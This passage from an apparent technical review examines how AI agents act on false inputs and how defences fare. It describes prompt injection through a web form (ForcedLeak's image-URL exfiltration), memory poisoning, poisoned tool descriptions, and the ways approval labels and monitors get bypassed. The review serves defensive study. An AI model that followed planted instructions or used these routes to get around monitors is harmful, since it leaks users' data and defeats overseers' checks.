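The simplest remedy is to tell the monitor not to rely on unverified claims. Hu instructed six open-weight monitors to count authorisation only if someone had verified it. With this instruction, losing the warning made no difference to approval on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, but it made more difference than before on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B then approved only about 2% of the safe requests, even when the note described their authorisation as verified. An organisation would therefore have to test the instruction on its own monitor, using both safe and risky requests.

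Asking the summariser for a faithful summary that kept the claim's status removed the effect when Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B wrote the summaries, but only part of it with the Qwen models. Putting the warning back at the end of the shortened note lowered approval rates by 15 to 27 percentage points, but they remained between 41% and 69%. This was tested on 15 requests per monitor where the chain had removed the warning.

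The wording of the warning also mattered. When the note described the authorisation only as "requester-reported", Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky requests, compared with 16% when the note said "UNVERIFIED". (Hu ran this test on a compressed version of the model, so the second figure differs from the earlier 9%.) A monitor given the source of a claim can still approve a request without accounting for whether anyone has checked the claim. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three monitors in this test.

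Hu proposes to carry the status as structured data instead, in a field attached to the claim, which the monitor reads directly before it approves an action. For a refund, the field might hold the refund number, the claimed approver and the value "unverified". Hu did not build such a system, but a related test shows one way it could fail. Llama-3.1-8B, used as a summariser, preserved the status in 10% of outputs when it was a field in JSON, a standard format for labelled data, and in all outputs when it was written in ordinary prose. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the field in at least 85% of outputs and the prose in at most 25%. The field therefore has to be kept separate from the text that language models rewrite.

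If the status were a structured field, an ordinary program could also check it. A formal checker like Soteria could require the value "verified" and reject "unverified" every time, however persuasive the rest of the note was. Hu's approval rates therefore don't estimate how often a formal checker would fail.

But if a language model sets the field to "verified" after reading a forged approval in an email, the checker will let the action through. The field adds protection if only a trusted approvals system can set it to "verified".

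### False facts in long-term memory

Agents with long-term memory can carry a false fact from one task to another. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network administration document that falsely lists re-entering passwords at a certain web address as standard procedure for staying connected to the WiFi. An agent that reads the document during an ordinary task stores the claim as network policy, because it has standing instructions to save relevant information.

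In a later session, a user asks about the WiFi and the agent retrieves the note. The document is no longer in the context, and current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, so the claim looks like the agent's own knowledge. In the same way, a false approval stored once could satisfy a permission rule each time a check consulted the memory.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the language model GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how often each agent stored a planted fact, and how often a stored fact influenced its behaviour in a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both stages.

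| Outcome for false facts | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the fact | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Stored fact influenced a later session | 5.93% | 42.12% |
| Both, as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 27% |

The large difference between the agents comes from how they use memory. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. A stricter rule about what to save is therefore a simple defence, though it may make the agent less useful on long tasks.

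Agents were more likely to store a false account of past work. In these tests, a file described a task as already completed, with the attacker's step included as a normal part of the procedure. OpenClaw stored 31.67% of these accounts and HERMES stored 73.33%. The stored accounts influenced later sessions in 11.72% of cases for OpenClaw and 35.45% for HERMES.

Filters designed for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, caught 84.44% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or other recognisable patterns, but 42.50% of those that looked like legitimate content, including false facts. PIGuard, a much smaller detector, caught 18.34% of the second group. Retraining it on memory attacks raised that figure to 46.66% but also raised its overall false alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%.

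Dash and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for other language models. In the email, Slack and web tests, the false text appeared in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. That instruction may have made the agents more careful than in ordinary use.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 496 security tasks in which they use working tools inside an isolated computer environment. In 104 of the tasks, someone has tampered with the agent's memory before the user makes an apparently harmless request. Across twelve language models, these tasks ended in an unsafe outcome 42% of the time on average, compared with 9% for tasks with malicious instructions in outside material such as emails and web pages.

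The gap suggests that agents rely on their own memory more than on outside text, but the comparison is loose because the two groups differ in their tasks and harms. Most of the memory tasks also plant a rule instead of a false fact. For example, a stored rule might require the agent to disable a security plugin whenever the user mentions a certain standard procedure. The 42% figure therefore measures how often agents act on corrupt memory in general, and the rate for false facts alone could be quite different.

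The scores also come from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which judged every run from a record of the agent's actions and their effects on the system. It was one of the twelve models tested and came first overall. Any bias towards its own work would distort the ranking more than the average across all twelve.

Li and colleagues ran these tasks on OpenClaw. In the study by Dash and colleagues, stored false facts influenced only 5.93% of the same agent's later sessions. The two studies used different language models and also required the agent to do different things. In the AgentCanary tasks, the user's request contains the phrase that activates the planted rule. A plain false fact has no such trigger, so OpenClaw has to search its memory, find the fact and judge it relevant before the fact can do any harm.

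## Cases from systems in use

In the experiments on robots and office agents, researchers chose which entries to falsify. The same weakness has appeared in working systems, where a control or its operators relied on information that only looked normal. Of the three cases below, only the first, at the software company Salesforce, involves an AI agent. The other two, the loss at the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets and the Stuxnet sabotage of a uranium enrichment plant, show only how rule checks depend on their inputs.

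### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many of its users also have Web-to-Lead, a feature that lets anyone create a record of a possible customer, or lead, by filling in a form on a public website. In 2025 the security firm Noma showed that a stranger could use this form to extract customer data, in an attack called ForcedLeak.

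The researchers put instructions in the form's description field, where they had no effect until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent then carried out the planted instructions along with the employee's request. Willison (2025) reproduces them as a numbered list. In one item, the researchers ask for the leads' email addresses, formatted to fit inside a web address. In the last, they ask the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contains that answer. To display an image, a browser has to contact the site that hosts it, so the request would carry the email addresses to whoever ran the site.

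Up to this point, ForcedLeak is ordinary prompt injection. But Salesforce also had a check that should have stopped the data from leaving. Its Content Security Policy, a set of rules telling the browser where a page may load material from, blocked images from untrusted sites. For an image address $u$ and a list $L$ of trusted sites, the rule was roughly:

$$\text{load}(u) \rightarrow \text{site}(u) \in L$$

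The list still included my-salesforce-cms.com, although that domain's registration had expired. The researchers bought it for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The image address matched an entry on the list, so the browser loaded the image and the data reached the researchers' server. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying that the theft "would have been impossible" without this step.

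The false input was an entry in the list of trusted domains. The entry was presumably accurate when someone added it, but it became dangerous once a stranger could buy the domain. An attacker can therefore make a record false by changing the situation it describes. Neither stricter control over who may edit the list nor a digital signature on it would have helped, because the list was genuine and unaltered.

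ForcedLeak was a demonstration in which the data went to the researchers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and says it "could have allowed" attackers to take data. Hackread lists customer contact details, sales plans, internal communications and historical records among the data at risk. Only organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on were exposed.

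Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, according to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). Salesforce took back the expired domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to any web address not on a trusted list. The company said this restriction would ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated through potential prompt injection" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Administrators now have to list every outside domain their agents need, or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

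Recovering the domain removed the false entry. The new enforcement checks more of the agents' actions against a list, which closes many other routes out, but it still depends on the list being right. Domains that customers add can also expire. A scheduled check of each domain's registration would catch a lapse, and someone who can only fill in a web form could not falsify the result.

A commentary published by O'Reilly cites ForcedLeak to argue for checking actions with ordinary program code instead of relying on filters that look for malicious text. In its example, a purchasing agent may pay only vendors in an approved registry, needs a person's consent to pay more than $10,000, and may never pay more than $50,000 on one invoice. The code rejects a proposed payment of $1.2 million regardless of what persuaded the agent to make it.

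That is good advice for the $1.2 million payment, but ForcedLeak got past this type of check, a fixed comparison with a list of allowed destinations. If a forger added a fake vendor to the registry and sent an invoice for $9,000, the payment would meet all three conditions. The commentary also recommends that the check take the balance from the company's own records rather than an email, but a forger may have altered those records too. The limits cap the loss on each forged invoice, but ten $9,000 invoices would cost $90,000 unless another rule capped the total.

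### Mango Markets and the price of collateral

Mango Markets was a platform where people traded cryptocurrencies and borrowed against what they held there. The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, alleged in a civil complaint that in October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, withdrew about $116 million in loans against collateral whose price he had pushed up himself. Eisenberg acknowledged his part in a public statement at the time and called it a legal trading strategy.

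Mango based each customer's borrowing limit on the value of their portfolio. To value its own token, MNGO, it used an oracle, a program that supplies outside data to software on a blockchain. The oracle calculated the price from trading on three other exchanges.

Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts. One account then sold the other perpetual futures, contracts whose value follows a token's price, covering about 488.3 million MNGO at $0.0382 each. Next, over about 20 minutes, he bought more than 4.5 million MNGO, concentrating on the exchanges that supplied the oracle. So few people traded the token that these purchases raised the price of the futures to about $0.54. The buying account's gain on paper was:

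$$488.3 \text{ million} \times (0.54 - 0.0382) \approx \$245 \text{ million}$$

The $245 million gain on paper made a loan of $116 million look well covered. The selling account lost the same amount on paper but held only about $5 million. When Eisenberg stopped buying, the futures fell to about $0.02, which turned the gain into a loss of about $8.9 million.

The platform's users had owned about $104 million in assets, so the withdrawals left the platform in deficit. After negotiating with members of the council that controlled the platform's software, Eisenberg returned about $67 million but did not return the other $49 million.

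The oracle correctly reported the prices people were paying on the exchanges. The false assumption was that the collateral could be sold at those prices. Buying 4.5 million tokens had helped raise the price fourteenfold, so nobody could have sold a position a hundred times larger without collapsing the price. Using three exchanges gave little protection because the same buyer could influence the price on all of them.

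Courts have disagreed over whether this counts as deception. On 18 April 2024 (the date given in BTC-ECHO's *Mango Markets*), a jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Prosecutors could bring the commodities charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

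The judge who acquitted Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg reasoned that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had not represented anything untrue. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes this passage and outlines the government's appeal. Prosecutors point to a user guide that told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts solvent until they repaid. They also argue that Mango's algorithm was not meaningfully different from the software banks use to approve loans. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports that a second judge relied on Eisenberg's acquittal when acquitting two brothers accused of taking about $25 million from automated traders.

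The engineering problem is that the number in the lending rule was not a safe guide to what the lender could recover. That holds whichever way the appeal goes, because the court had to decide a separate question, whether Eisenberg lied to anyone. The CFTC, the US regulator for futures and other derivatives, called the method "oracle manipulation" in its own civil case.

The day after the loss, the council voted to halt the platform. A lasting remedy has to make a brief jump in price less useful, for example by valuing collateral at its average price over time. The table shows Eisenberg's position valued this way. The calculation holds the futures at $0.54 for the full 20 minutes and at $0.0382 for the rest of each averaging period, which exaggerates the effect of the manipulation.

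| Price used to value the position | MNGO price | Gain on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Latest price at the peak | $0.54 | $245 million |
| Average over one hour | $0.205 | $82 million |
| Average over 24 hours | $0.045 | $3.4 million |

A one-hour average price would still have supported a large loan, while a 24-hour average would have made the attack nearly worthless unless Eisenberg could hold the price up for much longer. But an average also reacts slowly to a real crash, so a lender using only the average would overvalue the collateral. Version 4 of Mango therefore kept a slow-moving "stable price" beside the oracle's price and valued collateral for new loans at the lower of the two. This also prevents honest borrowers from immediately borrowing against a real price rise.

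A cap on position size would have limited Eisenberg's gain without any change to the price feed. His futures covered almost as many tokens as the roughly 500 million in circulation. With a cap of 5 million tokens, he would have gained about $2.5 million from the same price jump.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran and came to public attention in 2010. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control system security, reconstructed two Stuxnet attacks in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an early one on gas pressure and a later one on the speed of the centrifuge rotors. The pressure attack is the clearer example of false readings.

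The plant's centrifuges were fragile and often failed, so a protection system isolated the faulty ones by closing valves around them. Because closing valves can make gas build up elsewhere, the system also measured the pressure and opened an exhaust valve when it rose too high. Stuxnet infected the controllers that ran this system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to trap gas in the centrifuges. The operators' screens and the alarm software received the recording, so the operators saw a normal process and no alarm sounded. Stuxnet also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that high pressure registered as normal and the exhaust valves stayed shut.

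An attacker can easily produce self-consistent readings by replaying a recording. Values recorded together in normal operation already satisfy the equations that link the sensors, so the attacker doesn't have to know or learn those equations, as someone forging power-grid readings does. But the random noise in real measurements almost never repeats exactly, so a program that compared each reading with those from earlier minutes could have detected that the recording was looping. A longer recording would have made the repetition harder to find.

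Langner says the results of the pressure attack are unknown. The attackers could have wrecked many centrifuges at once, but he argues that they aimed for gradual damage that the plant's engineers would mistake for unreliable equipment. A pressure gauge with its own display, wired separately from the infected controllers, would have shown different readings from the recording.

### Why approved actions raise few alarms

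Mango's loss was obvious because the platform ran out of money. Many of the harms an office agent could cause are much smaller. Suppose an agent pays a $480 refund because of a false approval stored in its memory. The log then contains a request, an approval, a passed check and a payment, just as it would for a genuine refund. Nobody has a reason to review the payment unless an accountant compares it with other records or the supposed approver sees it and objects.

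Published incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents act on false information. They will tend to include large losses and weaknesses that researchers looked for, as Noma did. The O'Reilly commentary says that in ForcedLeak, every security control "saw legitimate traffic to a trusted domain". It also warns that companies grow more confident with each day a risky connection appears to cause no harm. If harmful actions pass the checks, a day without apparent harm is weak evidence that none took place.

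Even when someone notices the damage, the cause may be hard to establish, because the false entry may have changed or become accurate again since the agent used it. For example, once Salesforce had recovered its domain, the entry on the list was accurate again, and the list alone would not have shown that a stranger had owned the domain for a time. An investigator would need a copy of the input the check used when it approved the action. Without one, a forged input can look like a bad decision by the model or a clerical error.

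A company can look for these cases by sampling approved actions and comparing them with evidence the agent did not use, for example by calling the manager who supposedly agreed to a refund. If 1% of approved refunds are based on forgeries, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Reviewing only blocked refunds would miss all of these forgeries.

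## Tests of defences that track where information came from

A filter that scans an email for signs of attack can't distinguish a true approval from a false one with the same wording. Some newer defences limit what outside information can do once the agent has read it. Isolation sets the permitted actions from the user's request, before any outside text can influence them. Provenance tracking labels each value with its sources and checks the labels before an action goes ahead. In published tests, both stop nearly all injected commands, but they are much less effective against false facts and block many legitimate tasks.

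### Permitted actions worked out from the request alone

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, put a second planner beside the agent. This isolated planner receives only the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, and never sees an email, a web page or a tool's output. It writes a reference set of the actions the task should need, each consisting of a tool and its parameters. The ordinary agent meanwhile works as usual and reads whatever it likes. Before each of its tool calls runs, PlanGuard compares the call with the reference set:

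- If the tool and the parameters match an entry exactly, the call runs.
- If the tool is not in the set, PlanGuard blocks the call.
- If the tool is in the set but the parameters differ, a language model called the intent verifier decides whether the difference is harmless.

The verifier is there because two models rarely write the same thing the same way. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent might write it as "lastweek", which exact matching treats as a mismatch.

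Gong and Deng tested the system on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's output contains a planted command. DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the agent, the planner and the verifier. To make the agent easy to attack, they told it to execute any command it found in a tool's output. Overall, 72.8% of the attacks then succeeded against the unprotected agent. The table separates attacks that cause direct harm, such as transferring money, from those that steal data.

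| Defence | Attack success, direct harm | Attack success, data theft | False rejections, direct harm | False rejections, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.90% | 88.67% | – | – |
| Exact matching only | 0% | 0% | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| Exact matching and intent verifier | 0% | 0% | 0.97% | 3.28% |

The verifier makes the system usable, since few people would keep an assistant that refused a third of their requests. The zeros are less surprising. Gong and Deng call them structural because the planted text never reaches the isolated planner. The benchmark also has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks presumably called a tool irrelevant to the user's request.

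A harder attack would keep the user's tool and change a parameter, which leaves the decision to the verifier. The verifier reads the agent's stated reasoning, which the agent writes after seeing the attacker's text. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to hide instructions to the verifier inside a parameter, because dates, identifiers and amounts must fit strict formats. They did not test such attacks, and the body of an email has no strict format.

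They also acknowledge a limit that matters more for false facts. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the isolated planner can work out that the task needs a payment, but not the payee or the amount, because both are in the email it isn't allowed to read. The verifier has no trusted values to compare them with either.

Isolation doesn't help when the request itself contains every parameter. In the tank example, the operator asks for 700 litres, the isolated planner plans to add 700 litres, and the agent proposes the same. The call matches the plan, so it runs. PlanGuard was never meant to enforce a limit on the tank's level, but a plan check placed after it would still use the forged level of 200 litres.

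### One invoice payment through the labels

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the paper supplier's invoice in my inbox." The invoice is for $900, and an attacker has replaced the supplier's account number with their own.

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) divides this job between two language models. A privileged model writes a program for the whole task before it sees any outside data. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't call tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes the purpose as separating code from data, so that nothing in the email can change which steps the program takes. Here the program would find the invoice, have the quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and make the payment.

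The email can still change the values, so CaMeL labels the extracted account number with the email as its source. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a CaMeL rule that requires an email's recipients to come from the user. A similar rule for payments would block this one, because the account number came from the inbox. It would also block the payment if nobody had tampered with the invoice.

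Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use finer rules. Their monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. The operator writes the rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The invoice would pass through FORGE as follows:

1. The user's request enters the graph as a trusted event.
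2. The agent calls the mail tool, and the email enters as untrusted input.
3. The agent proposes a payment. The email was in the model's context at the time, so FORGE labels the payment "tainted".
4. FORGE checks whether the user asked for this kind of effect, looking only at the user's own words. The user did ask for a payment.
5. FORGE looks for the account number in the user's request and in a list of known destinations that the operator maintains. A number found in either place is "anchored".

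For a proposed action $a$ that sends something out, with a destination $v$, the last rule is:

$$\text{tainted}(a) \wedge \text{destination}(a, v) \wedge \neg\,\text{anchored}(v) \rightarrow \text{deny}(a)$$

The attacker's account is in neither place, so FORGE blocks the payment. If the supplier's usual account were on the invoice and the operator's list, the payment would go ahead, even though the agent had read untrusted text. FORGE checks only whether the account number appears somewhere trusted, not why the model chose it.

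The rules Palumbo and colleagues set out for this policy govern destinations, kinds of effect, and targets such as the file to delete, but not amounts. If the attacker left the account number alone and changed $900 to $9,000, the rules would allow the payment.

A defence also can't use labels to choose between two values from the same source. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to delete the largest file. The file names all come from the same listing, so they have the same provenance. FORGE therefore recomputes which file is largest and requires the agent's choice to match. This catches an agent that picks the wrong file, but if someone has falsified the sizes in the listing, the recomputation picks the wrong file too.

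A gap of this kind appeared in the tests. A user wanted a highly rated Paris hotel below a price ceiling, and a planted command asked for the most expensive hotel on the same dates. FORGE allowed the booking in three runs because the expensive hotel was in the trusted catalogue and FORGE had no rule about price ceilings or ratings.

### What the labels cost

Those runs used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with commands planted in tool outputs. Palumbo and colleagues used an agent based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o and tested each defence five times on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones. They compared their rules with a coarser policy from FIDES, an earlier system, which forbids consequential actions once the context contains anything untrusted. They also tested a simple form of isolation, in which a language model decides which tools to permit based on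 the user's request. In every row below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool outputs.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| FIDES policy on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
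| FORGE's rules on individual values | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The FIDES policy prevents the agent from completing many tasks because one untrusted email makes everything the agent does afterwards count as untrusted. Checking individual values instead recovers more than half of the lost tasks with about the same level of security. Even so, FORGE's rules reduced task completion by 21 percentage points when nobody was attacking.

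Most of the remaining attack successes were attempts that the monitor had blocked but the benchmark still counted. Excluding them lowers the attack success rate under FORGE to 0.2%. In every other case, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user. FORGE checks the agent's actions but not its replies, so a false recommendation reaches the user, who may act on it.

Runtime rules don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to enforce an airline's written policy on customer-service agents, and average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. FORGE returns a reason when it blocks a call, and the agent can often correct itself. FORGE's median decision time was less than a millisecond. The rules corrected the agent's own mistakes, much as Soteria's did, and the test involved no forged records.

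### A worst-case test

Zhou and colleagues build the labels into a programming language. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing a short Haskell program, and before it runs, a type checker rejects it if it combines values in a forbidden way. In one example, an agent compiles bibliographies. Only the function that fetches records from DBLP, a computer science database, can create a value of the type "Trusted", and the function that writes to the file accepts only that type. The agent can sort and filter the records but can't add a reference it made up. Across 100 tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

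The researchers tested resistance to attack on the Slack part of AgentDojo, which pairs 21 user tasks with 5 planted commands to make 105 cases. In this test, ELBA tracks the labels while the program runs. When a model reads untrusted data, the model's privileges drop to those of the data's source.

Ordinary attacks could not test this policy, because all four language models resisted all 105 injections even without it. Zhou and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker had already compromised the model. In ELBA, an agent reads outside data by handing it to a subagent together with a task. The researchers changed the code so that whenever the data contained the marker for a planted command, the subagent received the data without a task and treated the attacker's command as its instructions. They ran the 105 cases seven times, for a total of 735 runs per model.

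| Model | Resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, with policy | Resisted, without policy | Tasks completed, without policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 351 | 425 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 312 | 460 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 338 | 621 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 294 | 540 | 494 |

With Opus 4.7, the policy stopped 310 injections that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed 172 fewer tasks. (The benchmark had scored 29 of 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found that no data had leaked and no rule had been broken.)

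This is a good test because its result doesn't depend on how well a model recognises attacks, which could change with the next model or attack. But it only tests commands. The researchers made the subagent obey the attacker, and the policy kept it from doing anything privileged. They did not test a subagent that reads a false approval, believes it and reports it back. Under the same labels, the policy would block an action that relied on that report, whether the approval was true or false, because the action would need more trust than the report's source had.

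The policy also reduces the number of tasks completed when there is no attacker. Opus 4.7 completed 18 of the 21 Slack tasks without the policy and 10 with it. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same tasks, and its count fell from 15 to 5. They have an interest in ELBA doing better than CaMeL, and ELBA took about three times as long to run, but both systems completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

### When the tool descriptions are poisoned

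An isolated planner still has to know which tools exist. Many agents now learn this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers register tools and describe them in ordinary language. A malicious server can register a harmless-looking tool whose description contains an instruction to send all email to a certain address. An agent that reads the description can follow the instruction without ever calling the tool.

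Wang and colleagues explain how this attack would get past CaMeL. The privileged model reads the poisoned description along with the user's request and writes the attacker's address into its program. CaMeL labels any value the privileged model writes as coming from the user, so the address gets a false label and satisfies the rule about recipients. Wang and colleagues reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not run CaMeL in their experiments. The same reasoning applies to PlanGuard, whose isolated planner also reads the tool definitions. Gong and Deng's claim that it is "mathematically impossible" for an attacker to influence the reference set holds only if nobody has tampered with those definitions.

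*IntentGuard* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) compares the finished plan with the user's request. For each step, a separate judge model receives the request, the server's name, the chosen tool with its description, and the parameters. It doesn't receive the descriptions of other tools, so a poisoned description can affect its verdict only if the agent chose that tool. The judge checks whether the tool suits the request, then labels each parameter as stated by the user, a default from the tool's definition, or illegitimate. IntentGuard rejects the plan if any step fails.

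Cheng and colleagues tested this on plans from seven language models, drawn from a collection of 7,967 tool-call responses. The judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified between 96% and 99.5% of each model's plans, while the best alternative for each model correctly classified between 79% and 91%. Each check took about 7.3 seconds.

The judge still reads the chosen tool's description, which may be the poisoned one. The judge also has no label for true information that comes from outside. The supplier's account number is neither in the user's request nor a default, so it counts as illegitimate under the definitions even when the invoice is genuine.

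MindGuard, the system that Wang and colleagues built, looks inside the model to infer which inputs drove a decision. A language model's attention weights record how strongly each piece of its output draws on each piece of its input. MindGuard first filters out words that attract attention whatever they mean. It then adds up the squared weights between each part of the context and the tool call, which gives an influence score $w$. For every tool that the agent did not call, it computes:

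$$\alpha = \frac{w(\text{uncalled tool})}{w(\text{user's request}) + w(\text{called tool})}$$

If $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold, meaning that the description of an uncalled tool had a suspicious amount of influence, MindGuard flags the call and names that tool as the source. With Qwen3-8B and a threshold of 0.9, it caught 91.2% of poisoned calls and flagged 0.9% of legitimate ones made with a poisoned description in the context. Across the models tested, it named the right tool in at least 95.5% of the attacks it detected. It added less than a second and no extra calls to the model.

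Only someone with access to the model's internals can use this method. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that attention is not strictly causal and that they can't guarantee detection. An attacker might word a description so that it changes the decision while drawing little attention. The researchers argue that this would be hard, but they did not test it.

A more basic problem is that the ratio compares the influence of tool descriptions and leaves out the data the tools return, so it never flags a false figure in an email or a database. Including that data wouldn't solve this, because an agent paying an invoice is supposed to be influenced by the invoice.

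### Who supplied a value and whether it is true

A rule that uses only labels must treat two values with the same label alike. If managers approve refunds by email and forgers also send emails, the rule must accept both real and forged approvals or reject both. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved this trade-off. The label helps only if true and false approvals reach the agent by different routes.

In one of the FORGE tests, a team of agents researched drug safety, and an agent could query the US drug regulator's database only after a particular registration tool had approved it in the same session. An email containing the word "approved" would not have satisfied this rule. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

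Even there, the rule established only that the tool had given its approval, not that the agent deserved it. When the registration tool refused, FORGE told the agent to keep calling it until it gave approval. The structured status field that Hu proposed is likewise only as reliable as whoever sets it to "verified".

Palumbo and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on "faithful observation", meaning that the facts given to the monitor correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. This condition can be met even when an email contains false claims, because the graph correctly records that the email arrived, what it contained and which actions followed from it.

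Digital signatures have the same limit. The airline's lookup tool would sign the forged booking time, just as a tampered power meter would sign its own false reading. Signatures would stop an attacker from passing off an invented reply as a bank's, because only the holder of the bank's key can sign it. But someone could still reuse an old signed approval unless it names its refund and has an expiry date.

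Signatures are still worth having because they make labels harder to fake, and the poisoned tool description shows what a false label can do. They protect the record of who supplied a value, but whether the value is true still depends on the source.

The next table applies the two methods to the invoice. The first column of results is for PlanGuard, assuming it is given the request to pay the invoice in the inbox. The second is for FORGE, assuming it uses its published rules.

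| What arrives | Isolated planner | Rules on individual values |
|---|---|---|
| An order to email the company's files to a stranger | Blocks | Blocks |
| An invoice with the attacker's account number | Left to the intent verifier | Blocks |
| An inflated invoice with the supplier's real account number | Left to the intent verifier | Pays |
| A fake invoice for goods that never came, with the supplier's real account number | Left to the intent verifier | Pays |
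| An invoice with the attacker's account number, which someone has also added to the list of known destinations | Left to the intent verifier | Pays |
| A genuine invoice with the supplier's new account number | Left to the intent verifier | Blocks |

The last row is a false rejection. Any change to the rule that accepted the genuine account number would also accept the attacker's, because both come from an email and neither is on the list. The payment can pass only after somebody phones the supplier and updates the list.

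### Limiting the damage without knowing the truth

Defenders of these systems can reply that the systems were never meant to establish whether their inputs are true. Zhou and colleagues point out that a sound deterministic defence misses no violation of the policy it enforces, so it is useful as a conservative filter even if it rejects a lot of legitimate work. They cite Kolluri and colleagues, who propose using such filters to reduce the number of actions a person has to approve. On this view, nobody needs to know whether an invoice is genuine. If money can go only to known suppliers, a forged invoice can at worst cause the company to overpay one of them, and the company can ask for the money back.

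This is a good reply when the harm requires an unusual destination or action, as theft and data leaks usually do. It covers most of the cases that AgentDojo and InjecAgent test. An attacker who can change the facts but not the destination may have little to gain.

The reply is much weaker when the requested action itself does the harm. The operator asked for the tank to be filled, and the water goes into the right tank. The parent asked for the cold pan, and the robot brings a pan to the right child. In both cases, an authorised person gave the instruction and the destination is permitted. To limit the damage, the system needs either a reading that the forger couldn't change or a cap that applies whatever the level or temperature, despite the inconvenience of such caps.

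Sending the blocked actions to a person only passes the problem on. In the worst-case test with Opus 4.7, the policy reduced the number of completed tasks by 172 across 735 runs. In an office, somebody would have to review many of those tasks along with the attacks. If that person has only the email, they can't tell a true approval from a good forgery any better than the agent could.

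## Tests of defences that compare inputs with independent evidence

Some defences compare what the planner has read with a second source before they let it act, much as a clerk who doubts an emailed approval can phone the manager who supposedly gave it. Researchers have tried this with a machine's sensors, the transcript of a conversation and an agent's other memories. The comparisons stopped most forgeries when the attacker left the second source unchanged, but attackers who could also change that source often got through.

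### Two checks on a maintenance agent

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) proposes two checks for an agent that schedules machine maintenance. The agent reads sensor data and repair manuals, then raises a work order. An attacker might plant text in the manuals, distort the sensor readings, or do both.

A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of sensor data and predicts how many more cycles the machine will run before it fails. The main tests used simulated jet engines from a public NASA dataset, with predicted life capped at 125 cycles. ConfGuard puts a margin $q$ on either side of the prediction $f(x)$ for readings $x$, which gives a prediction interval:

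$$I(x) = [f(x) - q,\; f(x) + q]$$

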